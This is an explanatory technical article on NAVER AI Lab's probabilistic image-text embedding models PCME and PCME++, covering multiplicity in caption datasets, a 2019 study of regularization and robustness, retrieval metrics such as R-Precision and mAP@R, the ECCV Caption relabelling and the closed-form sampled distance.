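# Probabilistic Image-Text Embeddings from NAVER AI Lab: PCME, PCME++ and the Uncertainty They Measure

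## Background, and the 2019 study of regularization methods

PCME, PCME++ and ProLIP are machine-learning models that match images with text. They represent each image or caption as a probability distribution, because one caption can fit many images and one image can fit many captions. Most other image-text models represent each as a single point. Sanghyuk Chun led the work at NAVER AI Lab, a research group of the South Korean internet company NAVER. PCME appeared in 2021, PCME++ in 2024 and ProLIP in 2025. Chun has since moved, and *Multiplicity is an Inevitable and Inherent Challenge in Multimodal Learning* (Chun and Russakovsky, 2026) lists Princeton University as the affiliation of both researchers.

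### Embeddings, contrastive training and multiplicity

An embedding is a vector that a model computes for an image or a text, so that similar items lie close together. Models often scale every embedding to length 1, as Liu, Jiang and colleagues explain in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026). The vectors then lie on a sphere, and the angle between two of them measures how alike the items are. A search engine built on embeddings embeds the query and returns the stored items whose vectors are nearest. For image-text matching, one network $f$ encodes the image $x$, another network $g$ encodes the text $y$, and the dot product $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ is the similarity score. Embeddings that represent each item as a single point are called deterministic. A probabilistic embedding is a distribution, which in Chun's models is a Gaussian with a mean vector and one variance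 per dimension.

Contrastive training is the usual way to fit the two networks. It takes a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs and treats each image's own caption as the match and the other $N-1$ captions as non-matches. For the image $x_1$, the scores become probabilities

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(f(x_1)\cdot g(y_j))}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(f(x_1)\cdot g(y_k))}$$

and the loss is $-\log p_1$. Its gradient with respect to $f(x_1)$ is $\sum_j p_j\, g(y_j) - g(y_1)$. Each training step therefore moves the image towards its own caption and away from the others, and the push is strongest against the captions with the highest $p_j$.

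Suppose a dataset pairs one photograph with "a grey cat wearing a Santa hat" and a second, very similar photograph with "a grey cat in a Santa hat". Both captions fit both photographs. This is an example of multiplicity, where an item in one modality has several valid matches in the other. The dataset lists only the two original pairs, so training treats the other two as non-matches, which makes them false negatives. Since a caption that fits tends to have a high $p_j$, the loss pushes these pairs apart especially strongly. A batch with $K$ interchangeable pairs contains $K^2-K$ false negatives, which is two for the cats and ninety for a group of ten. Real datasets contain many false negatives. In COCO Caption, a standard benchmark, the average caption fits several images but is labeled with only one.

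If the image network maps both cat photographs to almost the same point, then the label for that point and a caption drawn at random from the two is "match" half the time and "non-match" the other half. Longer training cannot remove this uncertainty, which is called aleatoric because it comes from ambiguity in the data and not from the model's lack of training.

Multiplicity complicates scoring too. Take a caption that fits three images in a collection, and two models that return these first five results:

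| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | match | – | – | match | match |
| Model B | – | match | match | match | – |

Recall@k is the share of queries with at least one labelled match among the first $k$ results. If all three images are labelled, A succeeds on this query and B fails at $k=1$, while both succeed at $k=5$. R-Precision is the share of true matches among the first $R$ results, where $R$ is the query's number of true matches. Here $R=3$, so A scores 1/3 and B scores 2/3. Recall@k became the convention because it works with one label per query, while R-Precision needs the full list of matches, which few datasets have. People seem to prefer B. Chun and Russakovsky describe a 2022 experiment in which annotators compared ranked lists of this kind. The annotators' preferences agreed much more closely with mAP@R, a relative of R-Precision that also gives credit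 for placing matches early, than with Recall@k.

### The 2019 study: methods and measures

Before he turned to captions, Chun had worked on uncertainty in models that sort images into a fixed set of classes. Chun, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*, tested whether training techniques that need little computation make such classifiers more robust and their confidence more reliable. They presented the paper at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2019 and posted it online in March 2020. They complained that researchers had built computationally demanding methods, such as Bayesian networks and training on adversarial images, to fix fragile and overconfident networks, but had hardly compared these methods with regularization, the ordinary techniques that help a network do well on images it has not seen.

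The 2019 study tested five techniques, including Cutout, Mixup, CutMix and ShakeDrop, alone and in combination. Cutout blanks out a random region of each training image. Mixup blends two images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same ratio, so an image that is 70% cat and 30% truck has the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 truck. CutMix, which the same six authors had introduced that year, replaces a region of one image with a patch from another and mixes the labels in proportion to the area each image covers. PCME++ also uses Mixup and CutMix in training. ShakeDrop adds random noise to the features inside the network.

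The fifth method, label smoothing, changes only the target. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, so training always pushes the network to be more confident. Label smoothing gives each wrong class a small probability $\alpha/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $\alpha$ is usually 0.1. With 100 classes, each wrong class gets 0.001 and the correct class 0.901, and the loss is lowest when the network outputs those values.

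For the main experiments Chun and colleagues trained PyramidNet-200, a strong network of the time, for 300 epochs on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Besides the ordinary error on clean test images, they took five measurements:

- **Adversarial attack.** The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by a small fixed amount, here $\epsilon = 8/255$, in the direction that raises the loss: $x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. It takes one step.
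- **Corruption.** The test images pass through 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage, each at five strengths. The score is the average error over all 75 versions.
- **Occlusion.** A black square half as wide as the image covers its centre.
- **Expected calibration error.** The predictions go into 20 bins by confidence. In each bin one takes the absolute gap between average confidence and actual accuracy, and then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. A network that is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80% scores zero.
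- **Out-of-distribution detection.** A detector flags an image as unfamiliar when the network's top probability falls below a threshold. The score is the average detection error over seven sets of foreign images, two of them pure noise.

The last measure somewhat overstates every method's performance, because the authors used the best threshold for each one. Anyone deploying a classifier has to choose the threshold before the strange images arrive.

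### Results on CIFAR-100

The rivals were methods built for one purpose each. Adversarial training adds FGSM-attacked images to the training set, and adversarial logit pairing also pushes the network towards similar outputs for an image and its attacked copy. Other rivals added Gaussian noise to the training images, or added foreign images with a uniform label over all classes. The errors, in per cent, with lower numbers better throughout:

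| Method | Clean | Calibration | Out-of-distribution | FGSM | Corruption | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16.45 | 8.00 | 18.05 | 84.20 | 45.11 | 72.19 |
| Cutout + ShakeDrop + label smoothing | 13.49 | 1.45 | 18.40 | 69.59 | 43.86 | 26.33 |
| Mixup + ShakeDrop + label smoothing | 14.79 | 15.85 | 18.54 | 56.32 | 40.32 | 56.76 |
| CutMix + ShakeDrop + label smoothing | 13.83 | 5.26 | 18.89 | 62.72 | 44.99 | 34.96 |
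| Adversarial logit pairing | 24.75 | 6.67 | 21.57 | 51.32 | 50.04 | 92.27 |
| Gaussian noise | 19.49 | 9.79 | 25.16 | 85.08 | 42.01 | 73.23 |
| Foreign images (house numbers) | 38.80 | 46.37 | 43.53 | 97.35 | 67.03 | 79.13 |

Cutout with ShakeDrop and label smoothing has the lowest clean error and the lowest calibration error in the study. Adversarial logit pairing has the lowest FGSM error, but it misclassifies a quarter of the clean images, and its occlusion error of 92.27% is close to the 99% of random guessing. Gaussian noise has a similar but smaller tradeoff. It cuts the error on noisy images from 74.62% to 54.63% but raises the error on blurred images from 46.77% to 48.42%.

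The central finding, that specialised methods help mainly with the problem they were built for, has good support, but two of the comparisons are weaker than they look. Cutout trains on images with blanked regions, and the occlusion test also blanks a region, so Cutout's 26.33% is the score of another specialised method on its own speciality. Training on foreign images more than doubles the clean error and makes the detection of foreign images much worse. According to the study, this method had worked on easier datasets, but these results suggest that it failed completely on this one, so outperforming it here proves little.

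### Label smoothing against the paper's own table

Chun and colleagues write that label smoothing improves robustness to adversarial attack, calibration and out-of-distribution detection. They trained eight set-ups both with and without it, so their own table allows a direct check. The claim about attacks holds in all eight. The other two need qualifying (each cell gives the error without label smoothing, then with it):

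| Base method | Calibration error | Out-of-distribution error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.00 → 2.51 | 18.05 → 17.59 |
| ShakeDrop | 8.01 → 2.53 | 19.76 → 25.59 |
| Cutout | 7.67 → 4.24 | 28.73 → 17.92 |
| Cutout + ShakeDrop | 6.63 → 1.45 | 19.55 → 18.40 |
| Mixup | 7.89 → 15.20 | 39.09 → 28.56 |
| Mixup + ShakeDrop | 7.28 → 15.85 | 22.92 → 18.54 |
| CutMix | 4.92 → 7.91 | 10.95 → 13.56 |
| CutMix + ShakeDrop | 2.46 → 5.26 | 19.82 → 18.89 |

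Calibration improves in the four set-ups without label mixing and gets worse in all four with it. The error nearly doubles for Mixup. The authors acknowledge this exception and offer a plausible reason: Mixup and CutMix already soften the labels, and smoothing them again makes the network underconfident. Calibration error doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence, but if this explanation is right, the 15.20% error means that the network's accuracy is higher than its confidence. Underconfidence is less dangerous than overconfidence in most uses, but it makes the confidence scores just as useless as estimates of probability.

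The paper does not discuss the exceptions in the right-hand column. Label smoothing raises ShakeDrop's detection error by almost six points. It also raises the error of plain CutMix, which is the lowest in the study at 10.95%. All three fully regularized combinations in the first table detect foreign images slightly worse than the baseline. These gaps are under one point, and the paper reports no spread over repeated runs, so "no better" is a fairer reading than "worse". The conclusion that good combinations improve uncertainty estimates overall therefore rests on the calibration results, and those do not support it for Mixup.

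### The limits of a single-step attack

The FGSM column should be read with the most caution. The attack computes the gradient once, at the original image, and takes a single large step. If the gradient changes along the way, the step's direction can be a poor one, and the attack can fail even though some other change of at most $8/255$ per pixel would cause a misclassification. An attack that takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each would find some of those changes. The FGSM error is therefore a lower bound on the error under the worst perturbation of that size.

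The FGSM errors are lower bounds on the error under stronger attacks, so they cannot rank the methods. Mixup with label smoothing has an FGSM error of 55.84% and adversarial logit pairing 51.32%, but either could rise by an unknown amount under a stronger attack, which the study did not try. Label smoothing may have made the network harder to fool, or it may only have made the first gradient a less reliable guide for the attack. The specialised methods also had an advantage because they trained on the same attack that the test used, and Chun and colleagues cite evidence that adversarially trained networks overfit to the attack they trained on. They also state that regularization offers no provable defence.

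### ImageNet-C, then and now

The study's second set of experiments used ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. ImageNet-C applies the 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images. Its score, mean corruption error, is the average across corruptions of a network's error divided by that of AlexNet, a 2012 network, so AlexNet scores 100. The baseline scored 77.55, label smoothing 74.44, Mixup 71.88, and the two together 69.14. The best earlier model scored 69.3, but its training used copies of ImageNet repainted in other styles, which take a lot of computation to prepare.

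Without repeated runs, a lead of 0.16 is a tie, but that is still a good result for a method that adds very little computation. Mixup alone cut the error by five or six points on each of the four groups of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital damage). Adding label smoothing helped mainly with noise and weather, and made blur slightly worse. CutMix had the lowest clean error, but its corruption error of 78.29 was slightly worse than the baseline's. Unfortunately, calibration was not measured on ImageNet, even though the combination that did best on corruption was the one whose calibration error had nearly doubled on CIFAR-100.

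The 2019 results have since been surpassed, but later measurements agree with them to within about a point. In *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), Yang, Shi and colleagues report 76.7 for a plain ResNet-50, 75.2 with label smoothing and 71.7 with Mixup. The same network scores 66.5 under a modern training recipe with stronger augmentation and better optimisation, and ConvNeXt-base, a newer design, scores 53.6. Scale lowered the scores far more. *DINOv3* (2025) describes an image model with seven billion parameters that reaches 19.6 with only a linear classifier trained on top of its frozen features. SigLIP 2, which learns from image-text pairs, scores 30.0 in the same comparison. These models use vastly more data and larger images than ResNet-50 did, so the drop from 69 to 20 is little evidence about training tricks.

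ImageNet-C may not measure robustness to unfamiliar distortions well either. It was a fair test when networks were trained on clean, curated photographs. But blurred and over-compressed pictures are common on the web, and Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that models trained on web data have already been trained on such corruptions. They built six stranger distortions, including mosaics made from other pictures and images covered in stickers. In a test with 16 broad classes, one large model classified 99.8% of clean images correctly, but only 45.2% of the mosaics and 24.6% of the images with stickers. Even so, the best of the 58 models they tested matched or beat the best of 19 human observers on most of the distortions, so there has been real progress since 2019.

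Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are still weak against some spatial distortions. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models on images damaged in 133 kinds and strengths. The models mostly coped with noise and compression, but enlarging and warping the image lowered accuracy by up to 34 percentage points. A mild "glass blur", which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered it by about 8 points, more than a severe change of brightness did. Saxena and colleagues suspect that small spatial shifts disrupt the way these models cut an image into patches.

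Embeddings are sensitive in the same way. Liu and colleagues applied nine common edits, including JPEG compression and brightness changes, to images and measured how far the embeddings moved in six models. The models came from Meta's DINOv2 family and OpenAI's CLIP family, which is the best-known product of contrastive training on image-caption pairs. The embeddings of a picture's edited copies were often far apart, and glass blur cut accuracy by 9.4% in a classifier that compares image embeddings with the embeddings of class names.

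## PCME: images and captions as distributions

In *Probabilistic Embeddings for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, Chun, Oh and colleagues (2021) built Probabilistic Cross-Modal Embedding (PCME) from two earlier methods. One used distributions for images only, and the other gave each image or caption several points.

### Two predecessors

*Modeling Uncertainty with Hedged Instance Embedding* (Oh et al., 2018) tested distributions as embeddings on images of handwritten numbers with parts of the digits hidden behind black rectangles. If a rectangle covers most of the first digit, the image may show 17 or 47. A point embedding must lie near one of these or somewhere between them, while a distribution can cover both. With two-digit numbers and two-dimensional embeddings, nearest-neighbour identification accuracy on the damaged images rose from 58.3% with points to 76.0% with Gaussians. On clean images it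 rose only from 87.1% to 87.9%. The advantage also shrank when the embedding had more dimensions. With three-digit numbers and four dimensions, accuracy on damaged images rose from 80.3% to 81.6%. PCME uses 512 or 1,024 dimensions, so there was little reason to expect an 18-point gain from it.

In *Polysemous Visual-Semantic Embedding for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, Song and Soleymani (2019) introduced PVSE, which represents each item as $K$ points instead of a distribution. They judged distributions difficult and computationally demanding to learn. Each point comes from its own attention pattern over the image's regions or the caption's words, so one might concentrate on a dog and another on the beach behind it. Training pulls together only the closest of the $K \times K$ pairs of points, and search scores an image and a caption by their closest pair. Extra loss terms keep an item's $K$ points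 from collapsing into one and keep the image points and text points from drifting apart. One drawback is that $K$ is the same for every item, however vague or specific, whereas a distribution's variance can differ from item to item.

### From pixels and words to a match probability

PCME encodes an image with a ResNet, which outputs a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors. For a caption, it looks up each word in GloVe, a pretrained table of word vectors, and passes the sequence through a bidirectional GRU, a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions. Each encoder feeds two small networks, or heads, one that outputs the mean vector $\mu$ and one that outputs the variances. Both heads combine a summary of the whole image or caption with an attention branch borrowed from PVSE.

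The mean head scales its output to length 1. The variance head leaves out this scaling and two other operations that restrict the output's range. When Chun and colleagues added two of these three operations back, image-to-text R-Precision on their bird dataset fell from 26.3% to 23.8%.

To compare an image with a caption, PCME draws $J$ random samples from each Gaussian, with $J = 7$ in the experiments. Each sample is $\mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise, so gradients can flow back to both the mean and the spread. Every image sample $v^j$ then meets every caption sample $t^{j'}$, and the match probability is the average over the 49 pairs:

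$$p(\text{match}) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{j'=1}^{J} s(l_{jj'}), \qquad l_{jj'} = -a\,\lVert v^j - t^{j'}\rVert + b$$

Here $s$ is the sigmoid function, $s(l) = 1/(1+e^{-l})$, and training adjusts $a$ and $b$. On COCO, both start with an absolute value of 15. With these starting values, two samples match with probability 0.95 at distance 0.8, 0.5 at distance 1, and 0.05 at distance 1.2. The formula comes from Oh and colleagues, who applied it to pairs of images.

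The loss is $-\log p$ for a labelled match and $-\log(1-p)$ for every other pair. A batch of $B$ labelled pairs gives $B$ matches and $B(B-1)$ non-matches, so PCME still trains on false negatives. Its distributions can reduce the harm from these but not eliminate it.

### Why spread can lower the loss

If a labelled match is represented by two points that are far apart, with a logit $l$ of −10, the loss is 10. If the two items are spread out instead, and just one of the 49 sampled pairs lands close together, $p$ is about 1/49 and the loss is only 3.9. But if the match is clear and spread puts half of the sampled pairs far apart, $p$ falls from nearly 1 to 0.5, and the loss rises from nearly 0 to 0.69. Wide distributions therefore lower the loss for ambiguous items and raise it for unambiguous ones.

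The gradient shows the same thing in more detail. Take a labelled match with only two sampled pairs, whose logits are 2 and −1. Their sigmoids are 0.88 and 0.27. Differentiating $-\log p$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial l_k} = -w_k\,(1 - s(l_k)), \qquad w_k = \frac{s(l_k)}{\sum_n s(l_n)}$$

Each pair's weight is its share of the summed sigmoids, which is 0.77 for the close pair and 0.23 for the distant one. Chun and colleagues print a different weight, the softmax $e^{l_k}/\sum_n e^{l_n}$, which would give 0.95 and 0.05. In the appendix, they again call it a softmax, without deriving it, and note that putting all the weight on the closest pair would turn the loss into PVSE's. Both versions give more weight to sample pairs that already agree with the label, so distant pairs get more weight when the label is a non-match.

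The difference matters because the weight is only one factor in the gradient. With the correct weights, the close pair gets a push of 0.09 and the distant pair 0.17, so training still corrects the wrong sample more strongly. The printed softmax would reverse the order, to 0.11 and 0.03. The loss tolerates only samples that are far off. If the second logit is −5 instead of −1, its push drops to 0.007, whereas it would be 0.50 if the loss scored each pair separately and averaged the results, as the loss of Oh and colleagues does. The tolerance therefore comes from PCME's averaging before it takes the logarithm.

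In practice, the reward for spread was too weak to keep the variances up. PCME also has a VIB loss, which penalises each Gaussian for differing from a standard normal distribution. Without this loss, the typical $\sigma$ of an image in the bird experiments shrank to about 0.000002, effectively reducing the distribution to a point. With it, $\sigma$ was about 0.02. Retrieval hardly changed, with one precision score rising from 13.3 to 13.8 for text-to-image search and staying at 10.6 for image-to-text. The VIB loss therefore affects the overall size of PCME's variances more than the matching loss does, although the matching loss may still determine which items get more variance.

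### Results on birds

R-Precision needs a full list of matches, so Chun and colleagues made CUB Captions from 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with ten captions per photograph. Any caption written for a species counts as a match for any photograph of that species. The main test uses 50 species excluded from training, and $R$, the number of valid captions for an image, is about 590.

The species rule is cleaner than COCO's labels but not perfect. One caption, "this bird is white with black and has a long, pointy beak", surely fits more than one species.

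| Model | Image-to-text R-Precision | Image-to-text Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|
| PVSE, 1 point | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| PVSE, 4 points | 18.4 | 47.8 |
| PCME network trained with points | 24.7 | 46.4 |
| PCME, means only at test time | 26.1 | – |
| PCME, full match probability | 26.3 | 46.9 |

Most of PCME's gain over its own point version comes from training with distributions. Searching with only the means after training keeps 1.4 of the 1.6 points and avoids comparing 49 pairs of samples, a step PCME++ later removed. On species PCME had seen in training, the gain was only 0.2 points (20.7% to 20.9%). Text-to-image Recall@1 fell slightly on both seen and unseen species.

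In PVSE's two rows, the extra embedding points raised Recall@1 by seven percentage points but lowered R-Precision by four. These models used hardest negative mining, which trains against only the closest non-match in the batch. Without it, PVSE with four embedding points had a higher R-Precision (21.1%) and a lower Recall@1 (40.5%). Chun and colleagues suspected that hardest negative mining tunes a model for Recall@1 and little else.

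### COCO and the Plausible Match metric

PCME scored poorly on COCO by the usual measure, Recall@1. With 5,000 test images, its image-to-text score was 44.2%, against 55.1% for VSRN+AOQ, a model that finds objects in the image and then relates them to each other. Because COCO's labels miss many valid matches, Chun and colleagues proposed a second measure, Plausible Match R-Precision.

This metric uses COCO's object labels, which record whether each of 80 kinds of object appears in an image. A caption gets the same labels as the image it was written for. An image and a caption count as a match if their labels differ for at most $\zeta$ kinds of object, and the score is the average R-Precision for $\zeta = 0$, 1 and 2. PCME scored 34.1%, and VSRN+AOQ scored 33.0%.

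The lead is weak evidence for distributions, because the same network trained with points already scored 34.0%. The metric is also doubtful. A man serving in a tennis match and a man posing with a racket and a ball have the same object labels, but "a man serves" fits only one of them. A later paper from Chun's group, *ECCV Caption* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2022), found that people accepted only 65% of the metric's image-to-text matches and 57% of its text-to-image matches, even when the object labels had to match exactly. These figures cover only pairs that people had checked, all of which some model had ranked highly, so precision over the whole collection is probably even lower.

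### ECCV Caption

ECCV Caption was the group's replacement. The COCO test set contains 125 million possible image-caption pairs, too many for people to check, so the group used models to select candidates. They used 1,261 images and 1,333 captions as queries and took the top five results from each of five models: PCME, PVSE, VSRN, CLIP and ViLT. After removing duplicates, they sent 43,200 pairs to 970 crowd workers. For each pair, a worker chose between "100% YES", "Partially YES", "Mostly NO" and "100% NO", and both yes answers counted as a match. Each batch of 20 pairs included one known match and one known non-match to check the worker.

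The workers accepted 21,995 pairs, and the group added matches from CxC, an earlier relabelling of COCO. In the finished dataset, a caption has 8.5 valid images on average instead of 1, and an image has 17.9 valid captions instead of 5. These averages depend on a generous standard that counts partial matches. Workers answered "Partially YES" about as often as an unqualified yes for each model's suggestions. In the group's example of a partial match, the caption mentions one grey horse, but the photograph shows a grey horse and a white one. The dataset still misses valid matches that none of the models ranked in its top five.

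With this many labels, the group could use mAP@R, which Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) had proposed in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* because R-Precision ignores order within the first $R$ results. mAP@R is the sum of the precisions at the rank of each correct result among those $R$, divided by $R$. If $R = 3$ and two of the three results are correct, R-Precision is always 0.67, but mAP@R is $(1 + 1)/3 = 0.67$ when the first two are correct and $(1/2 + 2/3)/3 = 0.39$ when the last two are.

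Chun and colleagues ranked 25 models by mAP@R on ECCV Caption and by Recall@1 on COCO's smaller test sets of 1,000 images. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.47, which means that the two measures put roughly three out of four pairs of models in the same order. The correlation between mAP@R and Plausible Match R-Precision was much lower, at 0.20, so PCME's best result on COCO came from a measure that nearly ignores what people count as a match. The new scores also reversed PCME's lead:

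| Model | COCO 5K Recall@1 | Plausible Match R-Precision | ECCV mAP@R |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVSE, 2 points | 45.2 | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| VSRN | 53.0 | 29.7 | 42.3 |
| VSRN+AOQ | 55.1 | 33.0 | 40.9 |
| PCME | 44.2 | 34.1 | 37.1 |

(The first two columns are for image-to-text search, and the last averages both directions.)

PCME's old lead may have come partly from training without hardest negative mining. In the re-evaluation, PVSE with one point scored higher on Plausible Match without mining than with it, but lower on mAP@R.

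Starting from a better image network, a ResNet pretrained with CutMix, raised PCME's mAP@R from 37.1% to 41.7%. *Official Pytorch implementation of PCME* (Chun, Oh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the improved model scores 54.9% on text-to-image search, just above VSRN's 53.8%, but 28.6% on image-to-text search, below VSRN's 30.8%. The change in pretraining thus improved PCME on COCO far more than its distributions had on the measures that compare it with its point version.

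### What raises the variance

If distributions add so little to retrieval, their main value must be the variance. Chun and colleagues took the geometric mean of each COCO query's variances across dimensions and sorted the queries into ten bins by that mean. Recall@1 fell as variance rose. According to the plots in the published version of *Probabilistic Embeddings for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, the difference across the bins was about 30 percentage points for images but only about 6 for captions.

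Recall falls as variance rises, so variance is useful as a warning that a search may fail, at least for images. The fall is weaker evidence that variance measures multiplicity. A caption that fits ten images has only one labelled image in COCO, so even a perfect model would often miss that image at rank 1, and recall would fall as observed. But recall would also fall if high variance instead marked images that PCME encodes badly. More direct evidence for multiplicity came later from ECCV Caption, where images with higher PCME variance tended to have more valid captions.

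In a second test, the group covered a growing part of each image with a square and replaced words in captions with a placeholder. Variance grew in both cases. For captions, $\sigma$ roughly doubled in a toy model with two-dimensional embeddings of nine bird species. The effect was much smaller in the full COCO model. Plots in the supplement to *Probabilistic Embeddings for Cross-Modal Retrieval* show $\sigma$ rising by about a third for images when the square was 201 pixels wide, and by less than a tenth for captions, to which the group appended placeholders instead of replacing words. PCME had also trained on images with erased regions and captions with dropped words, so its training data already included similar damage.

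### The objection from recall

Pishdad, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-based Cross-Modal Retrieval with Probabilistic Representations*, objected that PCME had bought its precision at the cost of recall. They thought that distributions should improve an existing model without such a sacrifice. To show this, they took VSRN, copied its last trainable layers so that the copy could output variances, and replaced its similarity score with a distance between Gaussians that needs no sampling. They kept the original form of loss. The results for image-to-text search on COCO 5K were:

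| Model | Recall@1 | Plausible Match R-Precision | R-Precision on CxC's human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSRN | 50.2 | 29.7 | 34.3 |
| VSRN with distributions | 51.1 | 34.2 | 34.5 |
| PCME | 44.2 | 34.1 | 29.5 |

(VSRN's recall is lower here than in the previous table because Pishdad and colleagues ran the publicly released model themselves.)

A wider VSRN without distributions did worse than the original, with a recall of 45.3%, so extra parameters do not explain the gain. The gain was 4.5 points on Plausible Match but only 0.2 on human labels. The second figure is more reliable because Plausible Match uses object labels and admits many false matches. On Flickr30K, another caption dataset, distributions gave VSRN no clear advantage.

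PCME does rank low among the models, as the objection says, but its use of distributions is probably not the cause. Its recall on COCO was slightly higher with distributions than with points (44.2% against 43.5%). The low scores more likely come from its plain ResNet encoder, since VSRN works from the output of an object detector.

Pishdad and colleagues devised a better test of the variance than erasing. They took two small crops of a photograph, each with its own short caption, then made a larger crop containing both and joined the two captions with "and". The larger crop had a higher variance than the small ones, as it should, because a caption could mention more things in it. The joint caption correctly had a lower variance than the short ones, because fewer images fit a more detailed description. If the variance simply grew with the amount of content, the joint caption would have had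 the higher variance. They ran this test on their probabilistic version of VSE++, a simpler model than VSRN, not on PCME.

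## PCME++: a distance that needs no sampling

Pishdad and colleagues had shown that a probabilistic model can compare an image with a caption without drawing samples. In *Improved Probabilistic Image-Text Representations*, Chun (2023) introduced PCME++, which does this with a simpler formula. He presented it at ICLR in 2024.

Chun wanted to fix two faults in PCME. The first was the amount of computation needed to compare every pair of samples. In his comparison, with eight samples per item, PCME took 33% longer to train than PCME++. Sampled scores also don't work with the search software used for very large collections, because it indexes one vector per item.

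PCME's second fault was that its gradients can fade while its predictions are still wrong. Suppose a caption fits an image but the dataset labels the pair a non-match. If half of the sampled pairs lie very close together and half very far apart, the match probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. But each sampled pair falls on a flat end of the sigmoid, so the gradient is almost zero and training stalls. Chun suspected that the many false negatives in COCO often cause this.

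### The closed-form sampled distance

PCME++ averages the distance first and applies the sigmoid afterwards. Its closed-form sampled distance (CSD) is the expected squared distance between a random draw from the image's distribution and one from the caption's:

$$d(Z_v, Z_t) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Z_v - Z_t\rVert^2 = \lVert \mu_v - \mu_t\rVert^2 + \sum_i \left(\sigma_{v,i}^2 + \sigma_{t,i}^2\right)$$

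In each dimension $i$, the difference between two independent draws has mean $\mu_{v,i} - \mu_{t,i}$ and variance $\sigma_{v,i}^2 + \sigma_{t,i}^2$. The expected square of any random quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, so summing over the dimensions gives the formula. This derivation doesn't assume that the distributions are Gaussian, so the formula holds for any independent distributions whose means and variances are known, although Chun writes that other distributions, such as the Laplacian, would need sampling again.

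The match probability is $p = s(-a\,d + b)$, with $s$, $a$ and $b$ as in PCME, except that $a$ and $b$ both start at 5. Suppose an image has mean (0.6, 0.8) and variance 0.1 in each dimension, and a caption has mean (0.8, 0.6) and variance 0.2 in each dimension. The squared distance between the means is 0.08 and the variances add up to 0.6, so the CSD $d$ is 0.68 and the match probability is about 0.83. If both variances were zero, the probability would be 0.99.

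In PCME, spreading out two distant items could raise their match probability. In PCME++, variance always lowers it, whatever the other item is.

### How ambiguity raises the variance

The loss is the same function of $p$ as in PCME, but each pair now has a single logit, $-a\,d+b$. The gradient with respect to this logit is $p - m$, where $m$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so the gradient approaches zero only as the prediction approaches the label.

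Now suppose the same kind of pair is labeled a match one time in four during training. The average loss is lowest at $p = 0.25$, which with $a = b = 5$ requires a CSD of about 1.22. If the two means are equal, the variances must add up to about 1.22.

Similarly, across a whole batch, the matching loss raises an item's variance when the match probabilities of its non-matches add up to more than the gap between its labelled match's probability and 1. For example, suppose a caption fits four images in the batch and the model gives each a probability of 0.6. The gap for the labelled image is 0.4, while the probabilities of the three false negatives add up to 1.8. The loss therefore raises the caption's variance, which it would not do if the caption fit only its own image.

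The weak point of this argument is that it assumes equal means. The loss depends only on the total distance, so it would be just as low for two points 1.1 apart with no variance. In Chun's experiments, the matching loss alone did not keep the variances large. The sum of an item's $\sigma$ over all dimensions averaged 0.0002 without the VIB loss and 7.1 with it.

PCME++ inherits the VIB loss from PCME. For each dimension it adds

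$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma^2 + \mu^2 - 1 - \log \sigma^2\right)$$

multiplied by a small weight, 0.0001 in the main experiments. The term $-\log\sigma^2$ grows without limit as the variance approaches zero. Since PCME++ scales every mean vector to length 1, the $\mu^2$ terms add up to a constant, and the loss acts only on the variances. It pushes up the variance of every item, and the matching loss pushes back hardest on the items with clear matches. Ambiguous items end up with more variance because they meet less resistance.

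### Why the Wasserstein distance fails

The 2-Wasserstein distance, a common way to compare two Gaussians, looks similar. Its square is

$$\lVert \mu_v - \mu_t\rVert^2 + \lVert \sigma_v - \sigma_t\rVert^2$$

The Wasserstein distance depends on the means and on the difference between the spreads. Two very wide distributions with the same mean and spread have distance zero, as two identical points do, so a clear match doesn't push the model to shrink its variances. In the worked example, the squared Wasserstein distance is 0.11 and the match probability is 0.99, almost what they would be with no variance.

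Chun tested this on 1,500 artificial two-dimensional points in three classes. Of these, 450 were ambiguous, with labels that switched at random between two classes. He adjusted each point's mean and variance directly, without a network. The ambiguous points ended up with 1.82 times the average variance of the others with CSD (3.05 against 1.68), compared with 1.04 times with the Wasserstein distance.

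He then trained full models on COCO with different distances. On ECCV Caption, the relabelled COCO benchmark, the CSD model reached an mAP@R of 39.3%, while the Wasserstein model reached only 1.9%. This gap probably overstates how much worse the Wasserstein distance is. Its formula contains the same distance between means as CSD, and a version of PCME++ trained with points, which has only that term, reached 39.5%. The 1.9% therefore looks more like a failure in training than a result of poor uncertainty estimates. PCME's sampled match probability scored 39.1% in the same test, so CSD's main advantage over it is speed.

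### What the formula leaves out

CSD adds up the variances, so the matching loss depends only on their total. One caption may leave out a car's colour and another where it is parked, but the loss doesn't reward either caption's embedding for having more variance in the dimensions that encode the missing detail. The VIB loss doesn't either, since for a given total it is lowest when all dimensions have the same variance. The 1,024 variances of an item thus carry little more training signal than a single number would. Chun considers a full covariance matrix, which also records how dimensions vary together, but rejects it because it needs about a million outputs per item. A full matrix would not help with CSD anyway, because the formula uses only its diagonal.

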